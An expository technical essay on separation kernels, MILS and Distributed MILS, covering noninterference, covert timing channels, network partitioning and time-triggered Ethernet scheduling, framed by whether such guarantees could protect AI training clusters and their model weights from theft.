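# Distributed MILS: extending partition guarantees from one computer to a network, and the question of AI training clusters

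## Separation kernels, MILS and the training cluster

Distributed MILS is an approach to building secure computer systems that run on several machines. It grew out of MILS, in which a small kernel divides a single computer into isolated compartments and lets information pass between them only along channels that the designer listed beforehand. Distributed MILS applies one such list across a network. Most of the work on it took place in D-MILS, a project that the European Commission funded from 2012 to 2015. The intended applications included electricity grids, where a fault or an intruder in one part must not reach the rest.

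The companies that train the largest AI models have a similar problem at a much larger scale. They run hundreds of thousands of processors as one machine, and a training run produces the model's weights, a set of numbers that a thief could copy. Whether a MILS-style guarantee could cover such a machine depends on how the guarantee works on one computer and what assumptions it relies on there.

### Boxes and wires

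Around 1980 the favoured plan for a secure computer was to put everything critical to security into one program, the security kernel, prove that program correct, and ignore all other software. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, argued that the plan kept failing because a security kernel imposes one policy on the whole machine and ordinary functions have to break it, a problem that better kernels would not fix. For example, a military computer may have to prevent information from flowing from a higher classification to a lower one. Its print spooler (the program that queues files for the printer) has to read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest. It then cannot delete a low-classified file after printing it, because deleting counts as writing and the kernel forbids writing to a lower classification. Designers therefore exempted the spooler from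 the rule, along with backup programs and parts of the network interface.

Each exemption added another program to verify. A system's *trusted computing base* is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break the security policy. Here it included the kernel and every exempted program, and nobody had a good method for verifying that combination.

Rushby's alternative starts with a design that has no kernel. Each function has its own computer, and cables connect only the functions that need to communicate. His main example is a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a public network. A component called "red" receives unencrypted messages from the computer, and another called "black" puts packets on the network. Only two routes lead from red to black. One goes through a component that encrypts. The other bypasses encryption because the network has to read the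 address on each packet, and a small "censor" on this route passes only what looks like a proper packet header.

The rule for this device is that user data must never reach the network unencrypted. The device enforces it mainly by having no direct connection between red and black, so both can contain any software, however large or hostile. The censor is the only software that needs verifying (Rushby treats the encryption box as trusted hardware). Malicious code in red could still get data past the censor by hiding it in plausible-looking headers. Rushby claims only that a fairly simple censor can reduce the rate of such leakage to an acceptable level.

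Four computers are a lot of hardware for one small device, so Rushby brought back the kernel in a more limited role. His *separation kernel* re-creates the separate computers and the cables between them inside one machine, so that the software in each cannot distinguish its surroundings from a computer of its own. Each re-created computer is a *partition*, an isolated share of memory, processor time and devices, and the software running in it is a *subject*. The kernel contains none of the security policy. The rules for what a legitimate header looks like, for example, are in the censor.

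A kernel with so little to do can be tiny. The example in Rushby's paper, which British government researchers built for a PDP-11 minicomputer, took up about 5,000 words of memory. Separation kernels have stayed small since. *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) compares twenty of them, and the program sizes it lists, where available, are all below 10,000 lines of code. Size matters because people have to examine or prove all of the code.

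### Showing that no other wire exists

Showing that no other channel exists is harder than showing that an allowed channel works. Rushby's method is to cut the wires. In software, a channel from A to B is a shared object X that A can write and B can read. To cut it, Rushby replaces X with a private object X1 wherever A uses it, and with another private object X2 wherever B does. If A and B are then completely isolated, X was the only connection between them in the original system. Rushby concedes that this may look specious, because it proves something about one system and infers something about another, but the two differ only in the renaming of a few objects, and we can fully understand the consequences of that.

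"Completely isolated" has an exact meaning here. Let $R(s)$ be the part of the machine's state $s$ that the red partition can perceive, and $B(s)$ the part that black can perceive. Suppose the machine carries out an operation on red's behalf and moves from state $s$ to state $t$. Isolation requires

$$R(t) = f(R(s)) \quad \text{and} \quad B(t) = B(s),$$

where $f$ is the operation that a private machine belonging to red would have performed. The left-hand equation means that red's view changes exactly as it would on its own computer, and the right-hand one that black's view does not change at all. Four further conditions deal mostly with input and output devices. One of them, for instance, is that activity by a device outside red cannot alter red's view.

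Computer scientists call the general idea *noninterference*. Informally, it means that one subject's actions can affect what another subject observes only through a permitted channel. Red may send to the bypass and the bypass may send to black, but this does not permit red to send directly to black, which the design is meant to prevent. Specialists call this *intransitive* noninterference. Here, a *partition guarantee* is the claim, backed by evidence, that subjects affect one another only through the channels the designer specified.

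### MILS and its two levels

Aircraft makers were the first to use the idea widely. In the 1990s they began to run several functions on one shared computer, and they needed assurance that a failure in the passenger entertainment system could not disturb the flight controls. According to DeLong and Rudina's *MILS Architectural Approach Supporting Trustworthiness of the IIoT Solutions*, people working on security noticed around 2000 that kernels built for aviation safety might serve them too. The name MILS dates from those years and originally stood for Multiple Independent Levels of Security. It is no longer treated as an acronym, partly because "levels" suggests a ranking that the approach does not need. The US National Security Agency published formal requirements for separation kernels in 2007. Zhao and colleagues note that the agency withdrew them in 2011 but continued to recommend the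 kernels. Work since 2012 has gone into versions of MILS that span several computers or change their configuration while running.

*Separation and Integration in MILS* (Rushby, 2008), the clearest account of the method, splits design into two levels. Rushby left the report unreleased for years because he considered it unfinished.

At the upper level the designer draws a *policy architecture*, a diagram of components and one-way arrows like the one for the encryption device. Any flow not shown in the diagram is forbidden. Each arrow stands for a "port", the only patch of the sender's memory that the receiver can read, and the receiver cannot write to it. Without that restriction, an arrow from the bypass to black might let black read everything in the bypass's memory, including data that the censor had not yet checked. At this stage the designer ignores the overhead of adding boxes and arrows,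 and keeps splitting components until the ones that need trust are very simple.

The diagram is only part of the security policy. D-MILS's *Introduction to MILS* explains that the diagram sets the *maximum* flow of information, which trusted components then restrict further. In the encryption device, the arrows alone would allow red to send anything into the bypass, but the censor lets only headers through.

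The lower level is the platform, where the designer decides which boxes will share hardware. The platform must arrange the sharing so that no box can detect it. A separation kernel does this for a processor, the MILS Network System does it for a network, and other platform components do it for disks or screens.

The division helps when somebody has to argue that the system is secure. One part of the argument assumes that the components are connected as the diagram shows, and demonstrates that the trusted components then enforce the required policy. The other part shows that the platform provides those connections and no others. The evidence for the platform can be reused in systems with different diagrams. But the first part is no use if the platform lets information flow outside the connections in the diagram, so it is very important what the evidence for the platform is based on.

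### What a single computer supplies

It rests, to a large extent, on there being one of everything.

**One memory-management unit** translates every memory address a program uses and blocks those outside the program's allotted area. (Strictly, there is one per processor core, all controlled by the same kernel.) Only the kernel can change the translation tables, because only the kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode. The weak point is direct memory access, or DMA, in which a device reads or writes memory without going through the memory-management unit. Rushby's 1981 example banned DMA. The best-known proof in the field, presented by NICTA (2013), an Australian research centre, also assumes DMA is disabled. It is a noninterference theorem covering all 8,830 lines of C code in a kernel called seL4. Many newer machines have a second unit that checks memory accesses by devices. This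 helps, but DeLong and Rudina list several ways around it. For example, the unit works on whole pages of memory, so a device with permission to use a buffer can also reach any secret on the same page.

A single scheduler decides which partition runs when. If a partition can choose when to give up the processor, it can send a message by stopping early for a 0 and late for a 1. Rushby's remedy in the 2008 report is generally to fix the schedule in advance. The seL4 proof depends on such a schedule. In NICTA's *Above and Beyond seL4 Noninterference and Binary Verification PT 1* (2013), partitions take turns in a fixed order, and each may learn that another has run but nothing about its state.

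Even under a fixed schedule, a partition can pass information to the one that runs next by either emptying the processor's cache or leaving it alone. The next partition can detect which by timing its own memory accesses. The theorem does not cover timing channels. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof of secrecy holds only for channels that appear in the model of the hardware, which does not contain all the real ones.

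A separation kernel receives its table of permitted flows as configuration data and interprets it while starting up, as Zhao (2015) describes in *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels*. In a static MILS system, nothing creates a partition or a channel after that. The policy therefore enters the machine only at start-up, and anyone who wants to know what the machine permits can inspect the configuration data. The start-up code must also be correct. The seL4 proofs assume that seL4's boot code is correct, and make similar assumptions about the hardware, some assembly code and the behaviour of DMA.

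The separation kernel's guarantee is still probably as strong as software assurance gets, but it covers only one computer controlled by one kernel.

### The training cluster

A training cluster is built from *accelerators*, processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks and usually called GPUs. They sit in *nodes*, which are computers with ordinary processors, memory and network adapters. Very fast links join the accelerators within a rack or a pair of racks, and a wider network of switches joins the racks to each other. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's cluster in Ohio, which has hundreds of thousands of GPUs spread over several buildings and is due to grow to about a million. Its fast links join GPUs in groups of 72. Messages take longer to travel farther. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports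 that in an earlier Meta network for more than 100,000 GPUs, a message to another rack nearby took 7 times as long as one within the rack, while a message to a different zone of the same building took 15 times as long and one to another building took 30 times as long.

To train one model on many accelerators, engineers can split the calculations of a single layer among them, give different layers to different nodes, or place copies of the model on many nodes and feed each copy different data. Large runs combine these methods. After each batch of data, the copies must all make the same change to their weights, which requires a *collective operation*, a step in which many accelerators jointly combine or exchange data. In an all-reduce, every participant contributes numbers and receives the total. In an all-gather, accelerators that each store a slice of the weights send their slices to one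 another, so the weights repeatedly cross the network during training. The groups that communicate stay the same from one iteration to the next, according to *ACOS* (2026), a proposal for optical switches in training networks. The hardware is less steady, with Lee and colleagues reporting an average of about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions for the training runs of Meta's Muse Wonder models. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted roughly every 28 minutes.

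A training cluster fits this model less easily than the encryption device does. Every node has its own memory-management unit and scheduler, and nodes drop out and restart while the rest of the cluster keeps running. The adapters rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without involving the other's operating system. RDMA is a networked form of direct memory access, which Rushby banned and the seL4 theorem assumes is switched off. The wires that were lines on a diagram in 1981 are now switches and adapters with their own firmware.

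An intelligence service that wanted the weights could attack components that the proofs assume are trustworthy, such as firmware, start-up code or an adapter, in whichever of several thousand nodes was easiest to reach. It would have no reason to attack the kernel's 10,000 well-examined lines of code. If it succeeded, it would have the finished model without paying for the training, and the owner could not take the copy back. Which of the kernel's guarantees still hold across a real network, and can anything replace those that do not?

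## What a partition guarantee means across a network

A separation kernel controls the processor and memory of its own computer, but not the cables that connect it to others. D-MILS set out to spread one policy architecture over several computers, so that a designer could first define the components and the permitted connections between them, then decide which computer would run each component. *Distributed MILS (D-MILS) Specification, Analysis, Deployment, and Assurance of Distributed Critical Systems* (Rueß and Tonetta, 2015) promises guarantees "similar to a single MILS node" and names three: isolation, information flow control and determinism.

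Rushby's encryption device is a convenient test because it has only four boxes. Suppose that red and the encryption component (crypto) run on node 1, and that the bypass and black run on node 2. The arrows from red to crypto and from bypass to black each stay inside a node, but the arrows from red to bypass and from crypto to black now cross a network. The policy has not changed, so red's unencrypted data must still not reach black.

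### Three promises

Isolation on one computer means that a subject cannot access another's memory or interfere with its work. On a network, node 2's adapter also writes to memory, copying arriving packets there by DMA. A packet that lands in the wrong buffer has crossed a partition boundary, even if every subject on node 2 behaves correctly. If software reuses a buffer without clearing it, the old contents can leak. A faulty node can also flood the network and cut the others off, which a memory-management unit cannot prevent.

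Information flow control is harder to extend to a network. Within one computer, the receiver reads a port directly from the sender's memory. Two computers share no memory, so the platform has to imitate the port by sending copies of its contents, each with a label that identifies the channel. Anyone who can tap the cable can read a copy, and anyone who can alter its label can divert it to a different channel.

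One-way arrows also tend to become two-way, because a sender that must not lose data needs the receiver to report whether it is ready and whether the last message arrived. Rushby offers two remedies in his 2008 report. One is a trusted filter on the return path, which checks acknowledgements against the messages sent. The other is to run sender and receiver on a common schedule, with a fixed amount of data in each time slot, so that no acknowledgement is necessary.

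Determinism here means that messages arrive at predictable times. On an ordinary network, a packet waits in a switch behind other subjects' packets, so its arrival time depends on what unrelated subjects are sending. This dependence is bad for controlling a power grid, and it leaks information. D-MILS used time-triggered Ethernet, which sends critical messages at times fixed in advance.

Copying memory inside a computer almost never fails, but a network link fails if someone unplugs the cable. By default, Rushby treats every arrow as free of loss, error, tampering and eavesdropping. A designer who moves an arrow onto a network must either build a platform that restores those properties or mark the arrow as imperfect and check the security argument again. In the encryption device, eavesdropping on the arrow from crypto to black does no harm. Eavesdropping on the arrow from red to the bypass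 is unacceptable, because red is untrusted and may send anything over it, even though it should send only packet headers.

### A condition that ignores location

*Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security* (Chong and van der Meyden, 2014) states noninterference in a form that suits MILS diagrams. Let $D$ be the set of subjects, and write $u \rightarrowtail v$ if the policy lets information flow from $u$ to $v$. Every subject may send to itself, so $u \rightarrowtail u$ always holds.

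The machine changes state through actions, and each action $a$ belongs to one subject, $\text{dom}(a)$. Let $\alpha$ be the sequence of actions so far, $\epsilon$ the empty sequence, and $\alpha a$ the sequence $\alpha$ followed by $a$. Then $\text{obs}_u(\alpha)$ is what $u$ can observe after $\alpha$, and $\text{ta}_u(\alpha)$ is the most that the policy allows $u$ to know by then. It starts empty, with $\text{ta}_u(\epsilon) = \epsilon$, and grows by the rule

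$$\text{ta}_u(\alpha a) = \begin{cases} \text{ta}_u(\alpha) & \text{if } \text{dom}(a) \not\rightarrowtail u \\ (\text{ta}_u(\alpha),\ \text{ta}_{\text{dom}(a)}(\alpha),\ a) & \text{if } \text{dom}(a) \rightarrowtail u. \end{cases}$$

So an action by a subject with no arrow to $u$ adds nothing to what $u$ may know. An action by a subject with an arrow to $u$ adds the action itself and, at most, everything which that subject was allowed to know at the time. The machine complies with the policy if, for every subject $u$ and all sequences $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$,

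$$\text{ta}_u(\alpha) = \text{ta}_u(\alpha') \quad \text{implies} \quad \text{obs}_u(\alpha) = \text{obs}_u(\alpha').$$

For example, suppose red acts and then the bypass acts. Black is then allowed to know what red did, because the bypass could have passed it on. If the bypass acts first and red second, $\text{ta}_{\text{black}}$ is the same as if red had done nothing, so black must not be able to observe any difference. This basic condition does not limit how much the bypass passes on. Chong and van der Meyden restrict the information that may flow along an arrow by attaching a filter function to it.

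The definition does not refer to computers, so extending it to several nodes takes only two changes. First, the state becomes $(s_1, \ldots, s_n, w)$, where $s_i$ is the state of node $i$ and $w$ is the state of the network, including packets in transit and the switches' tables. Second, because networks lose and delay messages, each arrow from $u$ to $v$ that crosses the network gets its own box $c$, so that $u \rightarrowtail c \rightarrowtail v$. The box's actions are to deliver, delay or lose a message. Rushby recommends adding such a box for any imperfect channel. The distributed guarantee is the same condition applied to this larger machine and diagram. What a subject may learn does not depend on where it runs, and the boxes for two channels must not affect each other even when the channels share a cable.

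However, the condition can miss timing leaks because it accounts for the order of actions but not when they happen. Suppose an unrelated subject floods the network, delaying crypto's messages to black. The condition still holds because the model takes the order of events as given, regardless of what caused it. To expose the leak, one can add a clock that every subject sees and have its ticks trigger deliveries. The flood would then change what black observes after a given number of ticks without changing $\text{ta}_{\text{black}}$, so the machine would fail the condition.

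### Adding up the parts

Proving the condition for a whole distributed system in one piece would be very hard, so MILS argues from the parts. A platform component is *composable* if the subjects that use it behave as they would on separate hardware, even when some of them are malicious. Randell and Rushby (2007), in *Distributed Secure Systems*, write the step that a network needs as a sum:

$$\text{composable(kernel)} + \text{composable(network)} \Rightarrow \text{composable(kernel + network)}.$$

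They call this *additivity*. For the arrow from crypto to black, the kernel on node 1 gives crypto a port that only the MILS Network System (MNS) on that node can read. The MNS labels the message and sends it over the network to node 2, where another MNS copies it into a port that the node's kernel lets black read. Each link carries only what the policy lists. If the diagram has no route from one subject to another, no chain of links joins them, so information could pass between them only if some component broke its own rule.

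The MNS is software running in a partition, so it depends on the kernel beneath it. A node that acts on a label therefore relies on the kernel of the node that sent the label. An intruder who takes over node 1's kernel can send anything to any subject that has an incoming arrow from node 1.

The argument that additivity holds for a real network seems to have been closer to a plan for a proof than to a theorem. In 2008 Rushby left the mathematics to later reports and described it as formalising "a reasonable intuition". Rueß and Tonetta write that the model of the policy architecture will guarantee intransitive noninterference structurally. That is true of the model, where components with no arrow between them have no direct connection, but it does not show that the real kernels and cables match the model. The platform part of the assurance case (the structured argument that a system is secure)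 has to show this, and DeLong and Rudina concede that D-MILS "only shallowly elaborated" that part. The project treated the verification of individual components as a solved problem and worked on combining them.

It also depends on components interacting only through the listed channels, which requires several separate assumptions across a network. The endpoints must be authentic, so that a message labelled as coming from crypto did come from crypto. The nodes' configurations must also agree. If node 1's table uses the number 7 for the channel from red to the bypass, but node 2's table assigns 7 to black, both nodes can follow their tables perfectly and black will still receive unencrypted data. Checking each table by itself would not reveal the error, which is one reason D-MILS built a configuration compiler to generate all the tables from a single model.

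The network must also have no paths that the diagram omits, such as one through a second adapter that somebody installed for maintenance. Finally, channels that share equipment must not affect each other's timing.

### The Distributed Secure System

Rushby had dealt with most of these problems long before MILS had a name. *A Distributed Secure System* (Rushby and Randell, 1983) described a way to handle military secrets on ordinary, untrusted Unix computers. Each computer worked at one classification, such as Secret, and connected to the shared local network only through a small trusted box. The box let its computer communicate only with others at the same classification.

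The design keeps information apart in four ways:

- *Physical* separation puts Secret and Top Secret work on different computers.
- *Temporal* separation lets one computer do both at different times. In between, a trusted program clears its memory and disks.
- *Logical* separation is the work of a separation kernel. Inside each trusted box, it keeps the code that handles unencrypted data away from the code that handles encrypted data.
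- *Cryptographic* separation protects the network, where messages of different classifications share a cable, by means of encryption and checksums.

The cryptographic part needed the most care, because the computers might be hostile. Malicious software on a Secret computer cannot remove the encryption, but it can choose what to send, and an accomplice can tap the cable. If the box encrypts each 64-bit block separately, a message with the pattern XYYXY might come out as PQQPQ. If X stands for 0 and Y for 1, the accomplice can read 01101 without decrypting anything. Rushby and Randell therefore make each encrypted block depend on the ones before it, and start every message with a fresh random block.

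The software can still signal through the length, timing and destination of its messages. Padding messages to units of a fixed size, say 1,024 bytes, hides most of the variation in length. The boxes can disguise destinations by sending each other a steady stream of dummy messages, but this uses capacity, and the two authors leave each site to decide how much to use this way.

Messages could also be misdelivered. Network hardware has to read a packet's address, so the address travels unencrypted, and a fault or a wiretapper can change it. To detect this, the boxes compute a checksum over the whole message and encrypt the two together. Just repeating the true address inside the encrypted part would not be enough, because a wiretapper could splice the opening of an Unclassified message onto the body of a Secret one. Each classification also has its own key, so a Secret message that reaches an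 Unclassified box decrypts to nonsense and fails the checksum. Either measure would be enough, but the design uses both.

Files also had to pass upwards, from Secret to Top Secret, which raised the problem of acknowledgements again. The design puts a trusted file store between the two sides. A Secret computer publishes a file there and a Top Secret computer fetches a copy, so the two never communicate directly.

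The British defence ministry sponsored prototypes for about a decade and tried the system in 1994. Randell and Rushby call the outcome "a disappointing failure". At one site, the first attempt failed because the encryption keys contained errors, and bad Ethernet interfaces hampered the second. At another, the equipment missed key packets under heavy load. The third site, the Treasury, then gave up. They blame the technology and management practices of the time, and point out that similar designs work in aircraft. The reported faults were in reliability and speed, and none was a leak. Still, keys are a kind of configuration, and errors in them stopped a system whose security design had already passed an official evaluation.

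### Three designs for the network component

MILS replaced the trusted box with software. Wind River's *Multiple Independent Layers of Security (MILS) Network Subsystem Protection Profile (MNSPP)* (2008), a set of slides from a maker of embedded operating systems, outlines how to build and evaluate a MILS network subsystem (MNS). A *protection profile* is a set of security requirements for a type of product, such as a separation kernel, that evaluators can apply to many individual products.

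The requirements depend on who can reach the network. The slides call a network *closed* if physical security keeps unauthorised people away from its computers and cables. An *open* network has at least one point that a hostile party might reach. On an open network, the MNS has to protect information at every classification until it has authenticated the node at the other end. Encryption makes interception harmless, but the nodes still need a secure way to set it up. Closing the network keeps wiretappers out but doesn't protect against hostile software already running on a node.

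In the simplest of the three designs, each partition has its own adapter, driver and protocol stack (the software that turns data into packets and back). The kernel is then the only software in the node that needs to be trusted, although an adapter that can use DMA needs trust too. The design requires one adapter per partition and many copies of the same code. If all the adapters plug into one switch, the switch also has to keep the channels apart.

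A cheaper design lets partitions share adapters through a driver in its own partition. Each application partition keeps its own protocol stack, which can remain untrusted, but the driver joins the kernel in the trusted computing base. The driver must pass data only between a partition and the adapters that partition may use. It must also never misroute data from one local partition to another, an error the slides call an "illegal onboard U turn". If the whole encryption device ran on one computer, for instance, the shared driver could take a packet from red and hand it to black, and the packet would bypass both crypto and the bypass without leaving the machine. Wind River favoured this design because evaluators would have far less code to examine than if they had to approve a whole protocol stack.

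The last design moves the protocol stacks into separate partitions, between the applications and the driver. One application can then work with data of several classifications, using a different stack for each. Some code, possibly part of the application, must ensure that Secret data goes only to the Secret stack. That code has to be trusted, along with the kernel and the driver.

The slides defer several problems, including attacks that exhaust a node's resources. They also note that copying data between partitions is slow, while sharing buffers is a security risk. RDMA, which training clusters use, is fast partly because it avoids copying.

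The European project certMILS later drafted requirements for one piece of this, a driver that divides one physical network adapter into several virtual ones. Its *MILS Platform Protection Profile Network Interface Partitioning Module* addresses the threat that a partition will read or write traffic on a virtual adapter it has no right to use. The module assumes that whoever configures the system will not use the network to connect partitions that the kernel's policy keeps apart, and it leaves bandwidth limits out of scope. A driver could therefore meet these requirements and still let partitions signal by slowing each other's traffic.

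### One forbidden flow

Suppose now that the encryption device runs on two nodes as before, each with a shared driver. Malicious software in red is trying to get unencrypted data to black. Apart from the processors and start-up code, these components stand in its way:

1. The kernel on node 1 must stop red from writing to crypto's outgoing port.
2. The driver on node 1 must label each message according to the port it came from and ignore any address that red wrote in it.
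3. The adapter on node 1 must fetch the contents of crypto's packets from the right buffer, and not from red's memory.
4. Each switch on the way must leave the labels alone.
5. The adapter on node 2 must write arriving packets into the driver's memory and nowhere else.
6. The driver on node 2 must put red's messages in the port for the bypass, and not in the one for black.
7. The kernel on node 2 must stop black from reading the memory of the driver or the bypass.

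(The bypass is not on the list because it is on the permitted route.)

A failure in any one of the seven components is enough to break the guarantee, as is a mismatch between the two nodes' tables. This is close to the opposite of defence in depth, where every layer would have to fail. On a single computer, the guarantee would depend only on the kernel and the hardware it runs on.

Encrypting each channel with its own key gives more protection against misrouting. Suppose a small trusted component next to red encrypts everything bound for the bypass, and another next to the bypass decrypts it. One routing mistake by a driver or switch would then not be enough to expose red's data, because black would receive the message encrypted. The adapters would still have to be trusted unless something confined their access to memory.

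Even if everything on the list works, red may still be able to signal to black. Suppose crypto sends its packets at regular intervals, so that red cannot signal by choosing when to supply data. Those packets share a cable with red's messages to the bypass. On a gigabit link, a full-sized Ethernet packet occupies the cable for about 12 microseconds. If red sends one just ahead of crypto's, crypto's packet arrives up to 12 microseconds late. Black can read a late packet as a 1 and an on-time packet as a 0. Encryption does not help, because black does not need to read the contents. To close the channel, the network would have to deliver crypto's packets at the same moments whether or not red is sending.

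## How a time-triggered network separates traffic

D-MILS meant to close this channel with time-triggered Ethernet, or TTEthernet. Engineers work out a timetable for the critical messages beforehand and load it into every device. Kopetz, Ademaj and colleagues at the Vienna University of Technology came up with the idea so that safety-critical and ordinary traffic could share the same cables (*The Time-Triggered Ethernet (TTE) Design*, 2005). The Austrian company TTTech developed it into a product, and SAE International made the clock protocol an aerospace standard in *AS6802 Time-Triggered Ethernet* (2011). NASA's Orion spacecraft uses a variant, according to Loveless's *On TTEthernet for Integrated Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Networks*.

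### Agreeing on the time

A timetable works only if the devices agree on the time, but their clocks drift. Two clocks whose speeds differ by 100 parts per million drift 0.4 microseconds apart in 4 milliseconds. TTEthernet therefore corrects all the clocks every few milliseconds. In a fault-tolerant network, it does not rely on a single master clock, because the failure of that clock would stop everything.

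*Synchronisation masters*, which are usually nodes, supply clock readings. *Compression masters*, usually switches, combine the readings, and *synchronisation clients* simply adopt the result. The procedure below follows ECSS's *Time Triggered Ethernet* (2020), the public draft of a standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization:

1. Each synchronisation master sends a short timing message to the compression masters when its own clock reaches an agreed moment.
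2. Each compression master notes when the messages arrive. A fast clock sends early and a slow one sends late, so the arrival time shows how far off the clock is. Switches on the way record in the message how long they held it, and the compression master subtracts that delay.
3. The compression master takes a kind of median of the readings and sends it back, along with a list of the synchronisation masters that contributed.
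4. Each synchronisation master combines the results from the different compression masters and corrects its clock.

The median protects against a clock that is badly wrong. Suppose four clocks are off by −2, 0, 1 and 500 microseconds. The median error is 0.5 microseconds, while the average is about 125, and correcting the clocks by the average would make every good clock in the network wrong.

The ECSS draft requires at least four synchronisation masters and two compression masters to tolerate one faulty device, and at least seven and three to tolerate two. These numbers allow for a node that fails in any way, including by sending nonsense at random moments. The design assumes, however, that a faulty switch may lose messages or pass them to only some devices, but never fabricates a timing message. This assumption relies on each compression master containing two processors that check each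 other.

Several groups have proved parts of the protocol correct. Steiner and Dutertre (2010), in *SMT-Based Formal Verification of a TTEthernet Synchronization Function*, used a model checker to verify the function that combines the clock readings. A model checker is a program that searches a mathematical model for behaviour that breaks a stated rule. *Model based analysis of timed triggered ethernet* adds proofs of the wider clock protocol. While working on those proofs, the researchers found a poor design choice in the draft standard's combining function and proposed an alternative that keeps the clocks closer together. The proof files are public as *SAL and PVS Model of TTEthernet Synchronization Protocol*, so anyone can rerun them.

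### Three classes of traffic

Critical messages travel along *virtual links*. A virtual link runs in one direction, from one sending node to one or more receivers, so it corresponds closely to an arrow in a policy architecture. Each critical frame (an Ethernet packet without its short preamble) carries the number of its virtual link in place of an ordinary address. Every switch has a fixed table that lists, for each number, the port where frames should arrive and the ports where they should leave.

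The published standard, ECSS (2021), describes three classes of traffic:

- *Time-triggered* frames leave each device at the moments in the timetable.
- *Rate-constrained* frames may leave at any moment, but each virtual link has a maximum frame size and a minimum gap between frames. A link that allows one 1,518-byte frame every 2 milliseconds, for example, can never carry more than about 6 megabits per second. Frames from different senders may queue in a switch, so the delay varies, but engineers can calculate the longest possible delay in advance.
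- *Best-effort* frames are ordinary Ethernet. They use whatever capacity is left and may arrive late or not at all.

A switch receives a whole frame before forwarding it, so it has time to check the frame against the tables. Under the rules in the ECSS draft, it discards a time-triggered frame that comes in through the wrong port, exceeds the maximum length for its virtual link, or arrives outside its *acceptance window*, the short interval in which the timetable allows it. It also discards a frame if it still holds the previous one from the same virtual link. A switch that has lost synchronisation discards all time-triggered frames.

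For rate-constrained traffic, the switch keeps a credit balance for each virtual link. Credit builds up at the permitted rate, up to a limit, and each frame uses some. If a node sends too fast, the credit runs out and the switch drops the excess frames. These checks run on the switch, so malicious software on the node can't turn them off.

A switch may still be busy sending an ordinary frame when a scheduled one is due. The ECSS draft discusses three ways to handle this:

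- *Preemption* breaks off the ordinary frame, and the receiver throws away the fragment. (The draft's own requirements later rule this out, because they forbid switches to send incomplete frames.)
- *Shuffling* makes the scheduled frame wait for the ordinary one to finish. The wait can last 124 microseconds at 100 megabits per second, or about 12 on a gigabit link. Engineers can allow for it in the timetable, and it does not add up from one switch to the next.
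- *Media reservation* stops the switch from starting any other frame just before a scheduled one is due. The link may sit idle for the length of a full-sized frame, but the scheduled frame leaves on time.

Shuffling may be good enough for a control system, but not for the encryption device, because red used this delay to signal to black. Only media reservation makes the departure time independent of other traffic. Loveless, who calls this method "timely block", writes that engineers generally prefer it for time-triggered messages anyway.

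### A timetable for three flows

A timetable has to satisfy three kinds of constraint. Suppose flow $i$ sends a frame every $T_i$ microseconds, and each frame occupies a link for $L_i$ microseconds. Let $t_{i,l}$ be the time its first frame starts on link $l$.

Two frames cannot use the same link at once. So for any two flows $i$ and $j$ that share link $l$, and for all of their repetitions $a$ and $b$, one frame must finish before the other starts:

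$$t_{i,l} + aT_i + L_i \le t_{j,l} + bT_j \quad \text{or} \quad t_{j,l} + bT_j + L_j \le t_{i,l} + aT_i.$$

A switch cannot forward a frame that it has not yet received. If link $m$ comes after link $l$ on the route, then

$$t_{i,m} \ge t_{i,l} + L_i + d,$$

where $d$ allows for the cable, the switch's checks and the remaining disagreement between clocks. Finally, each frame must meet its deadline $D_i$, counted from the moment it starts on its first link:

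$$t_{i,\text{last}} + L_i - t_{i,\text{first}} \le D_i.$$

Take the encryption device on two nodes again, with one gigabit switch between them. Crypto sends full-sized frames to black, and red sends short headers to the bypass. To make a third flow, suppose that node 1 also runs an unrelated monitor, which reports to a recorder on node 2. With $d = 3$, the following timetable works (all times are in microseconds):

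| Flow | Period | Time on a link | Deadline | Node 1 to switch | Switch to node 2 | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto to black | 100 | 12 | 30 | 0–12 | 15–27 | 27 |
| Red to bypass | 100 | 2 | 10 | 22–24 | 27–29 | 7 |
| Monitor to recorder | 200 | 4 | 50 | 12–16 | 29–33 | 21 |

The pattern repeats every 200 microseconds. In each cycle, crypto and red send again 100 microseconds after their first frames, and the monitor sends only once.

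Node 1 holds red's header until 22 so that it meets its deadline of 10 microseconds. If node 1 sent the header at 12, straight after crypto's frame, the header would wait in the switch while crypto's frame went out. It would then reach node 2 at 29, 17 microseconds after it started. With three flows, a person can find such a fix by hand. In general the scheduling problem is NP-complete, as Pozo, Rodriguez-Navas and colleagues note in *SMT-based Synthesis of TTEthernet Schedules*, so engineers leave it to software.

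The scheduled frames take up 32 of every 200 microseconds on the link to node 2. Media reservation adds about 12 microseconds of possible idle time before each of crypto's frames, or 24 per cycle. The other scheduled frames follow crypto's without a gap, so they need no reservation. About 72% of the link is left for other traffic. If the engineers had spread the frames out, each would have needed its own idle period.

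With this timetable, crypto's frame starts towards node 2 at time 15, regardless of what red does. In real equipment, the delay still varies slightly, by less than 1 microsecond according to Loveless.

### What the timetable leaves open

A node that floods the network, whether through a fault or on purpose, cannot delay scheduled traffic. The switch drops the node's critical frames if they fall outside their windows or exceed their rates, and makes its best-effort frames wait. This protects traffic on a shared cable in roughly the way a fixed schedule protects programs on a shared processor.

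However, the switch cannot tell apart partitions within the same node. If the driver on node 1 put red's unencrypted data into crypto's slot, with crypto's label, the frame would pass every check and go to black. The current edition of the standard, SAE International's *AS6802A Time-Triggered Ethernet* (2023), explicitly leaves partitioning within a node to other mechanisms.

TTEthernet's timetable does not keep data secret, because it controls when frames travel and does not encrypt their contents. A virtual link's number does not authenticate the sender either, since it is only an entry in a configuration table. A switch can check that a frame arrived through the right port, but this only identifies the cable, and an intruder may have plugged a different device into it.

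TTEthernet also leaks information through the way it handles unused slots. If a node has nothing to send, the switch detects that no frame has arrived in the acceptance window and gives the time to other traffic. This saves capacity, but it can reveal to others that the sender was silent.

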